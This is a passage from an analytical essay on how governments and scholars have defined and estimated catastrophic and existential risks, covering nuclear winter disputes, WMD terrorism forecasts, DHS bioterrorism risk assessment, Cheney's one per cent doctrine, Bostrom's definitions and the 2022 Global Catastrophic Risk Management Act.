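| 500 warheads of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In each case hunger kills at least nine times as many people as the explosions. The smallest war would reduce the world's output of calories by about 7 per cent, a loss people could survive if they shared it. Xia and her colleagues assumed that countries would stop exporting food, so most of the deaths from hunger follow from a political assumption. They also assumed that farmers would not switch to hardier crops, which raises their estimate, and left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser and damage from fallout, which lowers it.

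Their calculation starts with the soot already high in the atmosphere, and Los Alamos scientists disputed that starting point. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues simulated the fires themselves for a war of 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. Most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and the climate hardly changed. Robock, Toon and a colleague objected that the simulated fires had burned a suburb with little fuel per square metre and had lasted only 40 minutes. Reisner's group answered that denser fuel did not change the result. A Livermore team found in 2020 that fuel density mattered a great deal. Smoke from thinly built areas soon washed out, while smoke from dense ones rose much higher. A small war in South Asia therefore seems close to the threshold for changing the climate, and nobody knows which side it would fall on. For a war with thousands of warheads, the smoke estimate could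 be much further off without changing the conclusion that the climate would cool.

### The National Academies and the UN panel

Congress asked for a new review in the defence act for fiscal year 2021. In 2023 a committee on nuclear risk, quoted on the blog Energy Skeptic, wrote that to its knowledge the government had not studied the effects of soot extensively. The review appeared in June 2025 as the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The review's committee examined classified models of the fires and proposed four standard scenarios for future research, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. The largest is less than half the size of the largest war Xia modelled. The committee thought that many earlier studies had assumed arsenals that no longer exist, and that countries would probably use about half their weapons.

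The committee found that uncertainty builds up at every step from explosion to famine, and is especially large for fires, smoke and how societies would respond. Researchers know much less about the fuel in cities than about the fuel in forests, partly because of the neglect that Eden described. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the effects of any of its scenarios. It recommended that several teams run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming. That would show whether the Rutgers and Los Alamos teams disagree about the physics or only about the fuel.

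At the study's launch, its members urged researchers to focus more on the "realm of possible outcomes" and less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. This is sensible advice for improving a model, but planners also need to know about the extremes to decide whether a war could be a global catastrophe. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) reports that scientists remain divided over the climate effects. Willis and colleagues wrote that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and that the indirect effects are less predictable.

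The UN General Assembly voted in late 2024 to set up its own panel of 21 scientists to carry out the first UN study of the subject since 1988. France, Russia and Britain voted against it. Britain argued that everyone already knew a nuclear war would be devastating. A supporter writing in Common Dreams replied in effect that important gaps in knowledge remained, and the size of the dispute over soot supports that view. The panel began work in 2025 and is due to report in 2027. Its remit covers climate, agriculture, public health and the world economy, as well as radioactive fallout, which the American review left out.

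## 1993 to 2013: catastrophic terrorism and attackers who are not states

Studies of nuclear winter assumed wars of a hundred or more warheads, which only governments could fight. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, American planners worried more about a small group obtaining a single warhead. A threat to retaliate might not deter a group that had no cities to lose and whose members were willing to die. Planners therefore paid more attention to who could get such a weapon.

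### Loose weapons and the Tokyo subway

*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) describes what alarmed Richard Lugar, a Republican senator, in 1991. Many Soviet weapons sites lacked basic defences, the soldiers guarding them earned very little, and the collapsing economy made bribery more tempting. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan suddenly had three of the world's eight largest nuclear arsenals on their territory. Lugar and his Democratic colleague Sam Nunn wrote a law under which the United States paid to secure and destroy these weapons. By 2005 the programme had destroyed 6,624 warheads, and no nuclear weapons remained in the three new states.

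Lugar thought the minimum standard for victory over terrorism was to keep every terrorist cell from obtaining weapons or materials of mass destruction, which set the capability threshold at zero. He pointed out that this standard was much more demanding than the arms control of the 1970s and 1980s, when a successful agreement might allow thousands of new warheads.

In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released the nerve gas sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people and sending thousands to hospital. They had used sarin against civilians the year before. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Terrorist Threat* notes that they had also tried to spray anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993. The attempt harmed nobody because they had grown a strain used in vaccines.

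Aum showed that a private group might want to kill thousands of strangers and could make a nerve agent. But it also suggested that killing on that scale with a nerve agent was difficult. The cult had trained chemists, a great deal of money and its own sarin plant, yet it killed far fewer people than Timothy McVeigh's fertiliser truck bomb, which killed 168 in Oklahoma City a month later. Aum seemed to lack skill, which is why planners now ask whether AI could supply it to non-experts.

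### The 1998 article and the attacks of 2001

Carter, Deutch and Zelikow (1998) named the new danger in *Catastrophic Terrorism*. They wrote that a successful attack with weapons of mass destruction could kill thousands or tens of thousands of people, and that the danger was greater than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Ashton Carter had been a senior Pentagon official, John Deutch had directed the CIA and Philip Zelikow had worked for the National Security Council. They drew on a Catastrophic Terrorism Study Group of academics from four universities.

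They also measured the catastrophe by how the country would respond. An attack, they wrote, would divide American history into "a before and after", as Pearl Harbor had done, and the government might respond by detaining suspects, watching citizens more closely and using deadly force more freely. If such measures count as part of the harm, the size of the catastrophe depends partly on what the victims' own government does. Earlier definitions left out the government's response, since McNamara's analysts counted only what the weapons would do.

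Carter and colleagues wanted the government to handle ordinary terrorism through the FBI and to give the Pentagon a leading role once an attack threatened to be catastrophic. They did not say how many deaths would move an incident from the FBI to the Pentagon, and left that decision to the president and the defense secretary. They also wanted an independent center to analyze the risk, as RAND had done for nuclear weapons, because they thought government agencies did such work badly. A writer in The New York Review of Books thought the article dramatized the threat and saw it as part of a new campaign.

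On 11 September 2001 nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people. The death toll and the American response matched the article's description, but the hijackers used knives and airliners, which were not on any list of weapons of mass destruction. Weeks later someone posted letters containing anthrax, a recognised weapon of mass destruction, killing five people, contaminating postal centres and closing a Senate office building. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

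A definition by class of weapon would therefore have included the letters and excluded the hijackings, while a threshold of 1,000 deaths would have done the reverse.

### A pressure cooker as a weapon of mass destruction

Congress had already broadened the list of weapons in 1994, when it made using a weapon of mass destruction a federal crime. The U.S. Code (2012) defines the term to include any "destructive device", which another section defines to include bombs, grenades, mines and rockets with more than four ounces of propellant. Ordinary explosives like these fall outside the UN's 1948 definition.

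The broad wording gave prosecutors a charge that carries up to life in prison, or death if the attack kills someone. They used it against McVeigh and Richard Reid, who failed to detonate explosives hidden in his shoe on an airliner. After two brothers killed three people at the Boston Marathon in April 2013 with pressure-cooker bombs, prosecutors charged the surviving brother with using a weapon of mass destruction.

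The breadth of the legal definition does little harm in court, where a jury can judge each case on its facts, but it can mislead when officials or journalists count cases. If a government reports 50 convictions for weapons of mass destruction, all 50 may involve pipe bombs, while a reader who has the 1948 meaning in mind will picture something far worse. Because the legal term indicates almost nothing about scale, later officials who wanted to single out the worst attacks needed another word, usually "catastrophic".

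### Catastrophic challenges

The Department of Defense adopted the word "catastrophic" in *The National Defense Strategy of The United States of America* (2005), which sorted threats into four kinds. Traditional challenges came from armies and navies, irregular ones from insurgents and terrorists, and disruptive ones from new technology that might cancel American advantages. Catastrophic challenges involved "the acquisition, possession, and use of WMD or methods producing WMD-like effects."

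The last phrase was presumably meant to cover hijacked airliners. The planners also counted acquisition and possession, so a state or group could pose a catastrophic challenge without attacking anyone. They cited North Korea as a country that posed traditional, irregular and catastrophic challenges at once. But they didn't say what effects would be "WMD-like", and American law after 1994 didn't clarify the term. The Army War College later published a monograph by one of the strategists who had developed the four categories, because there were still gaps in how officials defined and applied them. According to *The Quadrennial Defense Review*, an analysis by the Washington defence institute CSBA, Pentagon planning documents mainly emphasized attacks on the American homeland, especially by groups that were not states.

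The Department of Defense also stated that "even a single catastrophic attack" on the United States or an ally would be unacceptable. McNamara had attached percentages to "unacceptable" damage, but the Department now applied the word to any catastrophic attack, without mentioning how likely one was or what preventing it might cost. No defence budget could guarantee that no such attack would happen, so officials still had to decide which dangers to spend money on.

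### Fifteen scenarios

Emergency managers needed something more concrete. President George W. Bush ordered a set of common scenarios in December 2003, and the Associated Press' *Security Report Outlines Terror Scenarios* (2005) describes how several states put a confidential draft on their public websites by mistake. Federal agencies issued a later version as *National Planning Scenarios* (2006). It contains fifteen scenarios, twelve of them attacks. A table from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Adapting Community Call Centers for Crisis Support* gives the toll planners assumed for each, including these:

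| Scenario | Assumed toll |
|---|---|
| Ten-kiloton nuclear bomb in a city | Hundreds of thousands of casualties |
| Pandemic influenza | 87,000 deaths |
| Explosion of a chlorine tank | 17,500 deaths |
| Anthrax sprayed over a city | 13,000 deaths and injuries |
| Sarin in three office buildings | 5,700 deaths |
| Major earthquake | 1,400 deaths |
| Major hurricane | 1,000 deaths |
| Dirty bombs in three cities | 180 deaths |
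| Foot-and-mouth disease in livestock | None |
| Cyber attack on the payment system | None |

The agencies were looking for the smallest set of credible events that would show what responders needed to be able to do, which is why a cattle disease and a nuclear bomb appear together. A city that can treat thousands of people after a sarin attack, for example, is also better prepared for a chemical accident. The agencies weren't ranking dangers, and they wrote that they knew of no credible, specific intelligence that anyone was planning such attacks. They left out accidents at nuclear power plants partly because existing rules already required plans for those.

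In the nuclear scenario, terrorists build a simple bomb from highly enriched uranium stolen in Pakistan and drive it into a business district in a van. The planners calculated the fallout with a computer program that assumed nobody in its path would shelter or leave for 96 hours, which they acknowledged was a limitation of the program and not advice. They thought the most effective way to save lives would be to tell people downwind quickly whether to stay indoors or leave. The assumed toll leaves out most of the benefit of that response, so a mayor who treated it as a forecast would underestimate the value of a prompt warning.

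The pandemic scenario erred in the other direction, assuming 87,000 deaths. An article in Domestic Preparedness, written before COVID-19, called the planning assumptions irresponsibly optimistic, since experts had estimated that a severe pandemic could cause millions of deaths. COVID-19 later killed more than a million Americans. A planning scenario has no stated probability, so nobody could show in 2006 that 87,000 was the wrong number. Planners could only have asked whether hospitals prepared for 87,000 deaths would also cope with ten times as many.

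### The catastrophic incident

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast in August 2005, five months after the draft scenarios leaked, and killed more than 1,000 people. The government had special procedures for a "catastrophic incident", but the secretary of homeland security did not invoke them. Officials thought the procedures were for sudden disasters, and forecasters had seen Katrina coming for days.

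Congress wrote a definition of "catastrophic incident" into law on 4 October 2006. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2009) applies the term to any disaster, whether nature, terrorists or other people cause it, that brings "extraordinary levels of casualties or damage or disruption". The effects must be severe, but they can fall on an area's people, its economy, its environment, its infrastructure or the working of its government, or on the nation's morale. The definition can include hurricanes as well as bombings, and does not depend on how much warning there was.

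Congress passed a later version in 2022, which appears in the *Domestic Security* title of the U.S. Code and adds examples. An incident may qualify if it has a sustained national impact, may rapidly exceed the resources of local authorities and companies, or interrupts government so badly that national security could be threatened. Neither version specifies a number of deaths.

This makes the threshold relative to the place. A tornado that kills 50 people and flattens the only hospital in a rural county could exhaust the county's resources, while a train crash that kills 50 people in New York would not exhaust the city's. A relative threshold suits a law about sending help, because officials can find out in the first hours that the ambulances have run out, long before anyone can count the dead. It is less useful for comparing dangers in advance, since an incident could qualify because the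 area was poor or badly prepared. An incident with no deaths, such as a long power cut, could also qualify under the law if it disrupted enough of ordinary life.

### Cheney's one per cent

In November 2001 intelligence officers told Vice President Dick Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. The journalist Ron Suskind reports in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty when deciding how to respond.

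Cheney's 1 per cent was an unusual likelihood threshold because officials were meant to stop asking how likely a danger was once it reached that level. Engineers had used Walske's one in a billion to judge whether a danger was small enough to accept.

Suppose analysts report a 1 per cent chance that a group will set off a bomb that would kill 200,000 people, which makes the expected toll 2,000. A military operation would certainly stop the group but would kill 10,000 people. An official who multiplies likelihood by damage would reject the operation, because it would kill five times as many people as it could be expected to save. Under Cheney's rule, the official would compare 10,000 deaths with 200,000 and go ahead.

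The difference grows as reports accumulate. If the government receives 100 unrelated reports like this one, on average one is true, and acting on all of them would kill a million people to save about 200,000.

The rule also gives officials no reason to find out how likely a report is to be true, since a 1 per cent chance requires the same response as a 60 per cent chance. And it becomes contradictory when the response is dangerous too. If a raid into Pakistan had a 1 per cent chance of bringing down the government and leaving its nuclear weapons unguarded, officials would have to treat that outcome as certain as well. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who discussed the rule in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), had long made this objection to strict versions of the precautionary principle in environmental policy, which require action against any possible serious harm. Such a principle rules out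 every choice, because acting and not acting can both cause serious harm.

Cheney's instinct has some merit. As Carter and colleagues had argued, a nuclear explosion in a city would do damage beyond the deaths it caused, so a cautious government might reasonably give each of those deaths extra weight. In the example, an official who thought a death in a nuclear attack five times as bad as a death in the military operation would find the two options equally bad. Cheney's rule treats a 1 per cent chance as a certainty, which in effect gives each death in a nuclear attack a weight of 100, and nobody has defended that number. A 1 per cent chance is also enough reason to investigate. That is largely what happened in the Pakistani case, when Pakistan's government detained and questioned the scientists and the CIA's director flew to Islamabad.

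Critics blamed the rule for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. American officials suspected Iraq of hiding chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. The war killed more than 4,000 American troops and at least 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The rule may have made some officials less careful about the evidence, but in public they said they were sure Iraq had the weapons, not that a small chance was enough to justify invading.

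### Forecasts to 2015

By then several people had tried to quantify the danger. In late 2004 and early 2005 Lugar sent questions about attacks anywhere in the world to 132 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation, none of them serving officials. The 85 who replied included Fred Iklé, who had proposed locks for nuclear weapons in 1958, and Ashton Carter.

| Attack | Chance in 5 years, median (average) | Chance in 10 years, median (average) |
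|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% (16%) | 20% (29%) |
| Biological terrorism with numerous deaths | 10% (20%) | 20% (33%) |
| Chemical terrorism with numerous deaths | 15% (20%) | 15% (31%) |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city | 25% (27%) | 40% (40%) |

Lugar wrote that the answers suggested a combined risk as high as 50 per cent over five years and 70 per cent over ten. He warned that simply compounding the separate figures would not give the combined risk, because the four risks were not independent. Yet compounding the medians gives 48 per cent for five years and 67 per cent for ten, very close to his figures. If the risks rose and fell together, perhaps because the same few groups were behind all of them, the five-year figure could be as low as 25 per cent, the median for a dirty bomb alone.

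Accounts of the results soon left out the warning. CBS News reported that the experts had "concluded" that the chance was 50 per cent over five years, although Lugar had not asked them for a combined figure. A review by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) includes a 2005 thesis on detecting radioactivity in the lungs that cites the same number.

In December 2008 a congressional commission led by two former senators, Bob Graham and Jim Talent, published *World at Risk*. The commissioners thought terrorists were more likely to use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. They warned that, unless the world acted decisively and with great urgency, terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013.

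No nuclear, biological or radiological attack of the kind Lugar described happened by 2015. The worst poison gas attack of those years killed hundreds of people at Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, but Lugar had asked about terrorists, and the United States and many other governments held the Syrian army responsible. In April 2013 someone mailed letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator, but nobody died. Those letters fulfilled the commissioners' forecast only if ricin counts as a weapon of mass destruction even when it does no mass harm. American criminal law also counts bombs as weapons of mass destruction, so by that definition the Boston Marathon bombing the same month fulfilled the forecast.

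Arms Control Wonk (2009) looked back at Lugar's survey after four years and joked that 2010 would have to be a gruelling year if the five-year estimates were right. One quiet decade is weaker evidence against the survey's estimates than it seems. A 20 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion over ten years leaves an 80 per cent chance of none, and the result clearly refutes only the four respondents who had called a nuclear attack within ten years certain. It counts more heavily against Lugar's combined estimate of 70 per cent, which left a 30 per cent chance of a quiet decade. A combined estimate of 10 per cent would have left a 90 per cent chance, making the outcome three times as likely. That is reason to lower the 70 per cent estimate, but not enough to determine what the new one should be.

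The commission's forecast is even harder to test, because it applied only if governments failed to act. Governments did more after 2008 to secure nuclear material, and the commissioners could argue that this prevented an attack. But early in 2010 they gave the American government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack, which weakens that defence.

### Attackers who adapt

While Lugar was polling experts, DHS was trying to calculate the risk of biological terrorism in detail. A presidential directive required DHS to assess biological threats regularly, and according to the National Academies, DHS finished the first assessment on 31 January 2006. According to Okutani (2007), in *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC*, the assessment covered 28 biological agents and would help decide which ones defence research should address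 first.

The department used probabilistic risk assessment, a method from the nuclear power industry. Analysts drew a tree whose branches were steps in an attack, such as choosing an agent, obtaining it, growing it and spreading it. Intelligence analysts estimated the probability of each branch, and other specialists estimated the deaths at the end of each path. They then multiplied the probabilities along each path by the deaths at its end and added up the results to find each agent's share of the total risk.

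The method suits reactors better than terrorists, who can adapt to new defences. In 2008 the National Research Council criticised the method in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, a review DHS had requested. Its committee argued that the probability of an intelligent attacker choosing a given course should be an output of the analysis rather than an input from analysts.

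Suppose analysts think attackers would choose agent A 70 per cent of the time and agent B 30 per cent. An attack with A would kill 10,000 people and one with B would kill 8,000. The expected death toll is 7,000 plus 2,400, or 9,400. The government then buys a vaccine that cuts the deaths from A to 1,000.

| What attackers do after the vaccine | Expected deaths per attack | Fall from 9,400 |
|---|---|---|
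| Choose as before | 3,100 | 67% |
| Half of those who would have used A switch to B | 5,550 | 41% |
| All switch to B | 8,000 | 15% |

The vaccine saves 6,300 lives per attack if the probability of attackers choosing each agent stays fixed, but only 1,400 if every attacker learns of it and switches to the other agent. In that case, the money might have been better spent on a treatment that worked against both.

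The committee also objected to how DHS presented the results. The department gave each agent's risk as a share of a total set at 100, so if a new drug halved the danger from every agent, the results would look the same. Officials also could not use them to decide whether to move money from anthrax to influenza. The committee concluded that nobody should use the assessment for decisions until the department had corrected it.

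DHS had answered a draft of the report at length in *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008). DHS wrote that the intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and expectations when estimating the probabilities, so the attackers in the model were not mindless. In the committee's alternative, attackers chose whichever attack would kill the most people. DHS thought this gave terrorists too much credit, because even the government's models could not always predict how many people a biological attack would kill. A realistic version would have to start from what terrorists believed an attack would do, which nobody knew.

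The Department of Homeland Security also complained about the review itself. The same committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete" in an interim report, and DHS thought the committee had learned too little since then to justify changing its judgment. The chapter on epidemics dealt with a model that DHS was considering for 2008, and parts of the chapter closely followed an email from Marc Lipsitch, the Harvard epidemiologist, who had heard most of one presentation. A simpler analysis that DHS had run alongside the main one agreed with 75 to 80 per cent of its rankings. DHS also defended presenting risks as shares of the total, because the White House staff who used the results had said they wanted relative risk and the department could easily show the absolute figures.

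DHS was right that attackers don't always know which weapon would work best, as Aum's harmless anthrax had shown, but the committee had the better argument on the main point. Analysts can allow for an attacker's intelligence when they estimate the odds in 2006, but those odds assume the defences of 2006. The purpose of the assessment was to choose new defences, so the analysts would have to estimate the odds again for each one proposed. The department could have done that without assuming, as the committee did, that attackers know everything. It could have shown the results for several degrees of switching, as the table above does.

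The Department of Homeland Security publicly promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments, but the department itself would decide which recommendations met that standard. In 2016 it asked RAND (2018) for a broader comparison of natural and man-made dangers to identify the greatest risks to the country.

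## 2002 to 2024: from national disaster to global catastrophe and human extinction

DHS and RAND had been comparing dangers to the United States. Since 2002, a small group of philosophers and scientists had been studying dangers that could end humanity or permanently cripple it. In 2022 Congress ordered DHS to study those as well. Congress used the philosophers' main term, "existential risk", but defined it more narrowly.

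### Bostrom's grid

*Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). He called the intensity endurable if people can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if the risk kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | Death |
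| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would end intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A huge death toll is not enough to meet this definition. He classed a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. He also excluded a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, though it might be terminal for the cities it hit. A risk could be existential without a huge death toll if people survived but could never develop further.

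Bostrom's third dimension was probability, meaning the best subjective estimate available at the time. He therefore called the Trinity test the first man-made existential risk, although he knew that the atmosphere could not have ignited. Bethe had insisted that ignition was not a matter of probabilities. Bostrom's approach is more useful to someone who has to decide before the physics is settled, but it requires people to agree on whose estimate is best. In 1946 Bridgman, who knew little nuclear physics, could not rule out a disaster that Bethe considered impossible.

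Bostrom drew practical conclusions that fit awkwardly with national security planning. He argued that governments could not manage existential risks by trial and error, because nobody would survive to learn from a mistake. Each country would also tend to spend too little on prevention, since the whole world would share the benefit. He wrote that respect for national sovereignty was no excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk.

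### Permanent collapse

Later definitions kept the idea of permanent loss. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) reports that a 2008 book co-edited by Bostrom described the scope of existential risks as "transgenerational", covering everyone who might ever live. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's definition, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, which Willis and colleagues quote, included an environment so ruined that survivors could never rebuild civilization and a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever overthrow. The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) also counts irrecoverable collapse as an existential risk, and notes that global catastrophic risk has no single crisp definition.

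It is difficult to judge in advance whether the damage from a catastrophe would be permanent. If a war killed 90 per cent of humanity, about 800 million people would survive, roughly as many as were alive in 1750. Whether the war had been an existential catastrophe would depend on what their descendants achieved over many centuries. Willis and colleagues have low confidence in current understanding of how a catastrophe might cause civilization to collapse, or whether people would recover. Extinction is also less simple than it sounds, since some forecasting researchers count humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survive.

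These ideas had reached American intelligence officials by 2021, when the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range forecasts, discussed existential threats for the first time in *Global Trends 2040*. Its analysts described these threats as unlikely but very damaging, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, and thought technology could both create them and help reduce them. A paper for the UN's disaster-reduction office defined existential risk as extinction or "the irreversible end of development", which is close to Bostrom's meaning. Other officials used "existential" more loosely. Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, called climate change an existential threat, while Willis and colleagues expected the warming likely this century to be catastrophic for some regions but not for the whole world.

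### The 2022 Act, term by term

President Biden signed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defence act. The U.S. Code defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction". Global catastrophic risk is broader and covers events that significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide. The table applies both terms, and Bostrom's, to hypothetical outcomes.

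| Outcome | Existential for Bostrom | Existential under the Act | Global catastrophe under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A war leaves 50 million survivors, who never rebuild | Yes | No | Yes |
| A world dictatorship lasts forever but kills few people | Yes | No | Probably |
| A famine kills 2 billion, and the world recovers in a century | No | No | Yes |
| A pandemic kills 15 million, and economies recover in two years | No | No | Unclear |

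Congress's narrower definition suits a government better. Officials can apply it without a theory of humanity's potential, and the cases it leaves out still count as global catastrophic risks, which the department must also assess.

The Act defines a third term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", more loosely. It covers threats that may cause systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, or significant harm to civilization. The Act takes its definition of "critical infrastructure" from an older law about systems vital to the United States. Read literally, the term would include a cyber attack that destroyed the American power grid but no other country's.

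Congress gave six examples: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. The last example does not name AI. Like the final clause of the UN's 1948 definition, it leaves room for inventions lawmakers could not foresee, but it covers accidents as well as weapons. Congress was more interested in natural hazards than Bostrom was. He had left supervolcanoes off his 2002 list because he thought they were too unlikely to end humanity. In a later paper, *Existential Risk*, he argued that most of the danger comes from human activity, especially future technology.

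The U.S. Code gave the secretary of homeland security one year to send Congress a detailed assessment and requires another every ten years. Each must include expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. It must also list possible threats, even very unlikely ones, and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next decade.

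The department must then add to each of the federal government's joint emergency plans a strategy for meeting the basic needs of American civilians after a "catastrophic incident", a term Congress had already defined after Hurricane Katrina. Planners must assume that the disaster has knocked out several kinds of infrastructure and left state and local governments largely unable to function, while the armed forces are too busy fighting to help much. Congress wanted a plan that would work after almost any of the separate disasters described in the fifteen scenarios of 2006. The Act requires officials to study global catastrophes but not to plan how to prevent them, because the strategy is about relief, mostly for Americans.

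FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of its completion, and DHS must report to Congress a year after that. But Congress set no deadline for the strategy, so these later deadlines apply only if DHS finishes it. Willis and colleagues described their 2024 assessment as the foundation for these later duties. It is unclear whether DHS has written the strategy or held the exercise since then.

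### Six hazards and few probabilities

DHS and FEMA assigned the assessment to a research centre that RAND runs for DHS. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, dates its publication to the end of October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. Willis and colleagues covered the Act's six examples of risks, treating AI as the main emerging technology and including synthetic biology under pandemics.

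They reviewed unclassified literature, which they found through keyword searches in databases of scientific, government and private research. For each hazard they asked what could cause it, how the harm might unfold, what evidence existed and what governments could do. They judged consequences in four categories: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of government and the economy, and loss of human capabilities such as bodily health or control over one's surroundings. They wanted to include disasters that killed relatively few people but brought society to a halt.

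| Hazard | Likelihood reported | Quality of evidence | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | One 3,000-metre object about every 10 million years | Good, from craters and telescopes | Steady or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | One eruption of the largest class about every 15,000 years | Good that they occur, weaker on worldwide effects | Steady or falling |
| Climate change | Warming of 2 °C likely, more than 4 °C under 1% | Strong for the near term, weaker on tipping points | Rising |
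| Pandemics | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for accidents or engineered germs | Rising |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to more than 80% this century | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Rising by an unknown amount |

Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not building the assessment around probabilities. The evidence is sparse for most of the hazards, so they would have little confidence in any number, including one from a formal survey of experts. The hazards also arise in such different ways that a single scale would hide more than it revealed. They preferred to describe how each disaster might unfold, because planners could then test their plans against the description and look for places to intervene.

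This helps in designing safeguards but is less useful for dividing a budget. Even rough numbers can put some dangers in order. Over the Act's 30 years, the chance of a supervolcanic eruption of the largest class is about 0.2 per cent. The lowest estimate that Willis and colleagues list for a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 is 0.83 per cent, about four times as high. Hellman's estimate of 1 per cent a year implies about 26 per cent over 30 years. The two nuclear figures differ by a factor of about 30, yet both exceed the figure for supervolcanoes. Someone who considers nuclear war almost impossible would rank the two dangers differently, but would have to defend that view.

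The assessment also falls short of the Act's requirement for a combined estimate. Congress asked for estimates for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", but attached no such condition to the combined estimate. Willis and colleagues did not include a combined estimate among the tasks they took on, and their summary contains none.

### How likely is nuclear war?

Willis and colleagues collected the following estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs forecasting tournaments, and its "superforecasters" are people who predicted unusually well on earlier questions.

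| Source | What it estimated | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Large-scale nuclear war by 2100 | About 54% |
| Institute's nuclear experts | Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 8% |
| Institute's superforecasters | Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 4% |
| Survey by Sandberg and Bostrom | Human extinction through nuclear war by 2100 | 1% |
| Institute's nuclear experts | Human extinction through nuclear war by 2100 | 0.55% |
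| Institute's superforecasters | Human extinction through nuclear war by 2100 | 0.074% |

They also give Ord's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war within a century as 0.01 per cent. This seems to be a mistake, since the figure in his book is about one in 1,000, or 0.1 per cent.

Hellman's figure comes from compounding his central estimate of 1 per cent a year until 2100. He considers 0.3 to 3 per cent a year plausible, which gives roughly 21 to 91 per cent over the same period. His central estimate is 2,000 times the annual rate that, by his calculation, the Army's 1955 reasoning would have accepted for an all-out war.

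Hellman's figure and the forecasters' differ partly because they counted different events. The institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, whereas Hellman counted any large-scale nuclear war. Both could be right if about one such war in seven killed that many people. But this explanation fails if the Rutgers famine estimates are right, because they imply that even a war of 500 warheads would leave 2.5 billion people without food.

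Hellman derives his figure with probabilistic risk assessment, the method DHS had used for biological terrorism. If a crisis as grave as the Cuban one occurs every 25 years, and one in four such crises ends in nuclear war, the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent. If only one in forty does, the chance is 0.1 per cent. The historical record is too short to show which is right. Leaders also react to close calls, much as terrorists react to defences. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963, the year after the Cuban crisis, which may have changed the odds in later crises.

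In 2023 a National Academies committee published a study of methods for assessing the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. According to Willis and colleagues, the committee found "little direct evidence" for estimating the probability of either, because past examples are rare.

Willis and colleagues were more confident that a nuclear war would not kill everyone. They considered an attack that dropped fifty 15-kiloton bombs on each city of more than 10 million people. Even on worst-case assumptions, the attack would put less than 165 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, compared with at least 750 million from the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. Fallout could in principle kill more people. In 1976 the physicist Bernard Feld estimated that a ground burst with a megaton of fission yield would spread lethal fallout over about 1,000 square miles, so some 60,000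 such bombs would cover all the land on Earth. The world had about 70,000 warheads at its peak, but most were far smaller than a megaton. Extinction would probably require an arsenal built for that purpose, like the "doomsday machine" that Herman Kahn imagined. The assessment's summary omits this condition and warns that ecological damage could result in extinction, which could mislead an official who reads no further.

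Ord's book quotes Alan Robock, who worked on the Rutgers famine estimates, as saying that after a severe nuclear winter "you wouldn't have any civilization", but that people would probably not go extinct. If the survivors never rebuilt, that would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition but not by the Act's.

### Too little evidence on AI

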